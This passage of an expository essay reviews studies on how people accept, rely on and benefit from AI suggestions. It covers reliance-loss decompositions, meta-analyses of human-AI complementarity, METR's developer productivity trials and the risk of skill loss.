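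Acceptance also depends on how much is left to improve. In the day-trip experiment, people accepted more suggestions as the assistant learned about them, then far fewer after about ten interactions. The drop came because their trips were filling up, not because the assistant's estimate of their goals had become worse. They also became less likely to accept random suggestions.

Whether a proposal is accepted can also depend on who makes it. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026) analysed 3.9 million proposed edits to posts on a programming website. Accepted and rejected edits differed on all 35 features examined, but mostly by very little. The largest differences were in the proposer's editing history, especially how often reviewers had accepted their earlier edits. The ProSE formula does not include the proposer's reputation.

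### People who accept by default

A more serious problem is that ProSE assumes people who don't want to think will reject suggestions. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which many students did the opposite. Students on a data science course each wrote a short research proposal, and a language model then suggested eight revisions to it. Four were sound, and four had deliberate flaws, such as invented references or an irrelevant data source. One group accepted or rejected each suggestion, while another also had to write a reason for each decision.

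| | Decision only (65 students) | Decision with a reason (64 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

In the first group, students who accepted everything took the easy option, finishing in a median of 53 seconds, while the others took about two minutes. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with AI, one participant likewise described suggestions as "more like a default", and writers readily accepted text they only loosely agreed with.

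The information-cost model can describe such people if we reverse the habitual odds. If someone habitually accepts three proposals out of four and κ is 1, she has a 52 per cent chance of accepting a proposal that leaves her one point worse off. If people also tend to accept large proposals without much scrutiny, an assistant that learns from their responses will mistake acceptances caused by fatigue for approval.

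Experienced people may be less likely to accept an AI's proposals as written. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that authors generally edited AI-written abstracts less than other abstracts, but that those with doctorates edited them substantially more. The researchers suggest that less experienced authors mistook fluent writing for good writing. If so, a developer who counted light editing as success would give an assistant its highest scores for helping the people least able to spot problems.

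Students accepted about 73 per cent of suggestions when they did not have to give reasons and 64 per cent when they did, so the requirement made the assistant look worse by that measure. An evaluator could instead plant some flawed proposals and measure how much more often people accept sound proposals than flawed ones. The difference was 16 percentage points without reasons and 45 with them. However, the reasons took time to write, and many were as thin as "it's reasonable". Tao and colleagues also measured decisions about suggestions, not whether the finished proposals were better than the students' own drafts.

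These figures weaken the case for advice as a safeguard. Ana lost between 2 and 9 points when the assistant suggested the third pension plan and she compared it with her own choice. If she instead accepted the suggestion as often as the first group accepted flawed ones, her average would fall from 69 to about 37, or to about 49 at the second group's rate.

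## Trials with people: human alone, AI alone and both

The students who accepted flawed suggestions might still have written better proposals than they would have alone. We could find out only by comparing work finished with and without the AI. Trials that make this comparison give one group an AI and another group none, and some also measure how well the AI does by itself. The evaluator can then use as the baseline either the human alone or whichever does better alone, the human or the AI. People with AI help often beat the first baseline but not the second.

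### A perfect reasoner with the same information

Guo and colleagues add a third reference point, which is how well people could have done with the information they had. Suppose someone answers a question, sees the AI's answer, and picks one of the two. Their rational baseline is the score of whichever does better alone, the human or the AI. Their rational benchmark is the average score of a perfect reasoner who sees each question and both answers, knows how often each source is right on questions of that kind, and picks accordingly. This reasoner doesn't know the correct answer, so unlike the ideal maximiser she still makes some mistakes.

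The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which a person goes with the AI. It allows Guo and colleagues to split the shortfall in two:

R − B = (R − Rᵐ) + (Rᵐ − B),

where R is the rational benchmark, B is what people actually score, and Rᵐ is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as they do. The first part is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The second is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong questions.

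### Judging hotel reviews

In Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each form of assistance had its own group of 80 people, each of whom judged 20 reviews. People working alone were right 51.1 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, while the AI was right 87 per cent of the time. People who saw the AI's verdict were right about 62 per cent of the time, and those who also saw a statement of its accuracy were right 74.6 per cent of the time.

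The last group scored 23.5 points higher than people working alone, but 12.4 points lower than they would have by copying the AI every time. The hypothetical breakdown of 100 reviews below shows how that shortfall could divide. Its totals match those of the experiment.

| Reviews | Number | AI right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and AI agree | 50 | 44 | 44 |
| They disagree, and the text gives no reason to doubt the AI | 40 | 39 | 1 |
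| They disagree, and the text gives some reason to doubt the AI | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 87 | 51 |

The rational baseline is 87. A perfect reasoner follows the AI on the 40 reviews and herself on the 10, which gives 44 + 39 + 6 = 89. Suppose real people follow the AI in 30 of the 50 disagreements and get 75 reviews right in total. People who follow the AI 30 times do best if all 30 are among the 40 reviews where it is most reliable, which gives 79.5 right on average. The reliance loss is therefore 89 − 79.5 = 9.5 points, and the discrimination loss is 79.5 − 75 = 4.5 points.

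The perfect reasoner follows the AI in 80 per cent of disagreements. Rates of 60 and 100 per cent are equally far from that figure, but following the AI 60 per cent of the time lowers the score by at least 9.5 points, while always following it lowers the score by only 2. This is why Guo and colleagues measure reliance by its effect on the score. They also reject the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is accepting the AI's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. By that definition, the perfect reasoner makes five errors in our example, although nobody with her information could have made fewer on average.

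In the real data, the perfect reasoner did only marginally better than the AI alone. People had almost no chance of beating the AI, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementarity. They also found that telling people the AI's accuracy led to a smaller discrimination loss than highlighting the words that influenced its verdict. The reliance loss was similar in both cases.

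Their losses need careful reading for two reasons. They divide each loss by the gap between benchmark and baseline, which is only 2 points in our example, so modest losses become 4.75 and 2.25 times the possible gain. The benchmark is also hard to estimate when every review is different, because we can't tell from the data how often the AI is right on reviews just like a given one. Their main analysis assumes a perfect reasoner could have foreseen whatever happened, which would raise the benchmark in our example from 89 to 94. They repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which avoids this problem, and reached the same conclusions.

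### When the person knows as much as the AI

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that where earlier studies had reported that explanations improved human-AI teams, the AI would have done better alone. They therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged the tone of beer and book reviews or answered questions from a law school admission test. In every condition, people with the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone.

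Explaining the AI's answers did not significantly improve results compared with showing only how confident it was. Explanations made people more likely to accept its answers, whether they were right or wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspected that this over-reliance was limiting people's performance, but when Guo and colleagues reanalysed the law school questions, they found that it reduced performance very little. Most of the loss came from people choosing the wrong questions on which to accept the AI's answers, so telling them to trust the AI less would hardly have helped.

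A third reanalysis covered an experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and others, in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who had to make their own prediction before seeing the AI's came closer to the right level of reliance on the AI, but were slightly worse at telling when to rely on it.

The table shows some of these results alongside others that Bansal and colleagues collected. The last two rows come from one experiment, described in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). The AI in that experiment was equally accurate on both tasks. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and we calculated the gains.

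| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Both | Gain over human | Gain over the better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews (Lai and Tan) | 51.1 | 87.0 | 74.6 | +23.5 | −12.4 |
| Guessing someone's income category | 65 | 75 | 73 | +8 | −2 |
| Judging the nutrition in a meal | 46 | 75 | 74 | +28 | −1 |
| Fake hotel reviews (another AI) | 55 | 73 | 69 | +14 | −4 |
| Identifying birds | 81 | 73 | 90 | +9 | +9 |

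The bird identifiers improved less over working alone than most of the others did, but theirs was the only trial in which the human and AI together beat the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The last two rows fit this idea. If people and the AI made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right on 88 per cent of the hotel reviews and 95 per cent of the birds. Both tasks therefore left about 14 or 15 points to gain over the better of the two, but only the people who knew birds gained any of them.

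Bansal and colleagues' method also shows how much the choice of questions affects the result. A developer who wanted to demonstrate complementarity could test a product only on questions where people and the AI do equally well, even if its users mostly face questions where one does much better than the other.

### Averages over hundreds of experiments

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They combined results from different tasks using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, with a small correction for small samples. People with an AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person did better than about 74 per cent of unassisted people. But the combination did worse than the better of the human alone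 and the AI alone, with a g of −0.23.

The combination outperformed both the human and the AI when the human was better alone (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI when the AI was better alone (g = −0.54). Combinations did worse than the better of the two at choosing among set options and somewhat better at creating things such as text or images, although that gain was not statistically significant.

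Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. AI agents found the studies, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The table compares the two analyses, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
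|---|---|---|
| Compared with the human alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is good evidence that the pattern is real. But only 171 of the 1,955 results in the newer analysis include a score for the AI alone. The other 91 per cent can show that people did better with an AI, but not whether the AI would have done better alone. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains over the human alone, which may mean that some disappointing results were never published.

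Choosing the better of two measured scores makes the baseline slightly too high. Suppose the human, the AI and the combination are all right 75 per cent of the time, and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points. The higher of the human's and the AI's scores will then average 76.7, so the combination will seem 1.7 points worse on average, even though it is equally accurate. This bias shrinks when the human or the AI is far ahead, so it is unlikely to explain the large losses from combining them in experiments where the AI was clearly better.

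As AI systems improve, the two baselines, human alone and AI alone, may move further apart. If the AI in the fourth row of the earlier table rose from 73 to 90 per cent and people using it rose from 69 to 80, their gain over working alone would grow from 14 to 25 points, but they would trail the AI by 10 points instead of 4. A regulator could describe this change as better assistance or as a stronger case for removing the human.

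The choice of baseline should depend on what the alternative is. If a hospital could let the AI decide alone, it would do better without a doctor who makes the AI's decisions worse. If the law requires a doctor to decide, the AI's solo score shows only how much room there is to improve. Lai and Tan, for example, argue that governments should not have the authority to block information automatically, so they looked for ways to help people judge it. The better of the human and AI averages can also be too low a baseline. Suppose half the doctors in a hospital are right 90 per cent of the time, the other half 60 per cent, and the AI 80 per cent. The human average is 75, so the baseline is 80. But the hospital could reach 85 by replacing only the weaker doctors with the AI, even if no doctor worked with it.

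### Learning when to trust an AI's confidence

People might get better at telling good advice from bad as they see how it turns out. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, study how quickly this could happen. In their model, a person repeatedly makes a yes-or-no decision. She has some confidence h that the right answer is yes, then sees the AI's confidence b and decides. Afterwards she learns the right answer, whichever way she decided.

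Her regret after T decisions is the expected value of

Σ_t [max_a μ(a | h_t, b_t) − μ(a_t | h_t, b_t)],

where μ(a | h, b) is the average value of decision a in cases with those two levels of confidence, and a_t is the decision she made. The baseline is therefore the best rule based on her confidence and the AI's. It is close to Guo and colleagues' rational benchmark, except that the reasoner sees only the two levels of confidence and not the case itself.

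Suppose a doctor thinks infection is unlikely in a group of patients, the AI is 80 per cent confident that each one is infected, and 60 per cent of them are. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best rule is to treat them all, which is right 60 per cent of the time. A doctor who never treats them is right 40 per cent of the time, so her regret is 20 percentage points per patient. The ideal maximiser would be right every time, but the other 40 points don't count towards her regret because she can't tell from the two levels of confidence which patients are uninfected.

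Learning the best rule can take a long time because the doctor may have to learn separately about every combination of her confidence and the AI's. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that for any learning method, regret in some situation grows at least in proportion to √(|H| × |B| × T), where |H| and |B| are the numbers of confidence levels that the person and the AI use. An AI that reports 100 levels instead of one can therefore make this minimum ten times as large.

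Learning is easier if the person's confidence and the AI's are aligned, meaning that yes never becomes less likely when one or both grow more confident of it and neither grows less confident. For each level of her own confidence, the doctor then has to learn only the threshold of AI confidence above which she should treat. She might treat patients she is unsure about when the AI is above 40 per cent, and patients she thinks are healthy when it is above 85 per cent. Every past patient helps her choose these thresholds, because she can work out what she would have done under any of them. Regret then grows no faster than about √(|H| × T log T), however many levels the AI reports.

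Learning algorithms were tested on records from two experiments. In one, 703 people predicted the outcome of a card game, and in the other, 471 people dated paintings, detected sarcasm, recognised cities or guessed incomes from census data. The algorithms worked through the recorded confidence levels in random order. Those that looked for thresholds had lower regret than one that learned about each combination of confidence levels separately, except on the census task. There, the answer "yes" did not become steadily more likely as the AI's confidence rose.

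This suggests that a developer could make an AI easier to learn from by adjusting how it reports confidence, without changing its answers. But the learners were algorithms with perfect memories, so the tests don't show that people would learn as quickly. The theory also assumes that the person always finds out the right answer. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the customer would have repaid it, and a doctor who doesn't treat a patient may never learn whether the treatment would have worked.

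### Slower, but convinced they were faster

People may not notice whether an AI is helping them unless they measure it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI, which left 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the strongest models for programming at the time.

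| | Effect of allowing AI on the time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers would have believed that AI cut the time to 80 minutes, when it actually raised it to 119. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent, but even a 2 per cent slowdown is far from the 20 per cent reduction the developers believed in. If we scored this assistance by the users' own beliefs, it would pass easily.

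The developers could choose whether to use AI on the tasks where it was allowed. A developer who cared only about speed and judged correctly when AI would help could not have been slower, on average, with that choice. The slowdown therefore suggests that they misjudged when to use it. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times, at about 0.6 both with and without AI, so they weren't bad at estimating time in general.

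The developers may have cared about more than speed. Some said that working with AI took less effort, though the researchers couldn't tell whether this contributed to the slowdown. If an hour with AI is less than 84 per cent as tiring as an hour without it, a task that takes 19 per cent longer is still less tiring. Time per task doesn't measure this benefit, just as the value of a choice doesn't measure the effort of making it.

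The trial did not score AI working alone, so it can't show whether the developers should have handed over their tasks completely. Becker and colleagues mention early evidence that AI agents could often write the core of a solution but left out work the projects required, such as tests and documentation. They also warn against applying the result to other settings, since these developers knew their projects unusually well.

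In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial were 18 per cent faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. The 47 new developers were 4 per cent faster, with an interval from 15 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. Both intervals include zero effect, and METR considers both results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

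Some developers refused to take part. Of those who did take part, between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has five such tasks and five others that take 4 hours by hand and 3.6 with AI. If she submits only the second kind, her measured time saving will be 10 per cent, although AI would save her 77 per cent across all ten tasks. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, but that the data are only very weak evidence of how much larger.

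Asking people would avoid this problem but bring back the misjudgement. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. A preliminary look at people's public work also suggested that some of the highest estimates were too high. These figures don't contradict the trials, because they describe value rather than speed, but an evaluator shouldn't use them instead of measuring the outcome.

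### What the no-AI group leaves out

When a trial takes AI away from people who are used to it, their score may not show how well they would have done if they had never had it. Suppose a group scores 70 on a task without AI and 80 with it. After a year of using AI, they still score 80 with it, but they are out of practice and score only 60 without it. A similar group that never had AI has improved to 75.

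| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI users at the start | 80 | 70 |
| AI users after a year | 80 | 60 |
| People who never had AI, after a year | – | 75 |

A trial that compared the users with and without the AI would find a gain of 10 at the start and 20 after a year, so their loss of skill makes the AI look twice as helpful. Compared with people who never had the AI, the gain has shrunk to 5. Similarly, Turner's test compares an AI with never switching it on, while Carey and Everitt's compares it with shutting it down after it has already had an effect. An evaluator needs a group that never had the AI to distinguish the two gains, and such a group becomes harder to find as more people use AI every day.

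The loss of skill matters most if people sometimes have to manage without the AI. In this example, if the AI is unavailable more than a quarter of the time, its users are worse off than people who never had it. The loss may also matter when the AI is working, because people who are out of practice may be worse at spotting its mistakes. The experiments with birds and hotel reviews suggest that this could erase a team's advantage over the AI alone.

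We know little about how often working with AI harms people's learning or skills. Vaccaro and colleagues say their 2026 averages don't establish how it affects learning or the retention of skills. They cite a study of high school mathematics by Hamsa Bastani and others, whose title states that generative AI without guardrails can harm learning. For a student, this harm may matter more than any help with the exercise, since the exercise is meant to teach. A trial could measure it by testing everyone without AI some time after the assistance ends.

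A trial also misses what happens outside the task it measures. Some of METR's developers chose different kinds of work when they had AI, or did something unrelated while an agent worked. If an agent takes an hour and the developer spends 50 minutes of it on another project, the task could count as either 60 minutes or 10. Others said the quality of their work, such as how many tests or how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI. In the first trial, the developers wrote 47 per cent more lines of code with AI for each hour they had expected a task to take. The extra code might improve the software or give other people more to maintain.

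METR is considering several changes to its trials. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from holding some back, but the work would be less realistic than tasks they chose themselves. Assigning each developer to use AI on all tasks or none would address some of the problems with choosing tasks, but even more developers might refuse to take part. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade them to work without AI, but would leave less time to detect a loss of skill.
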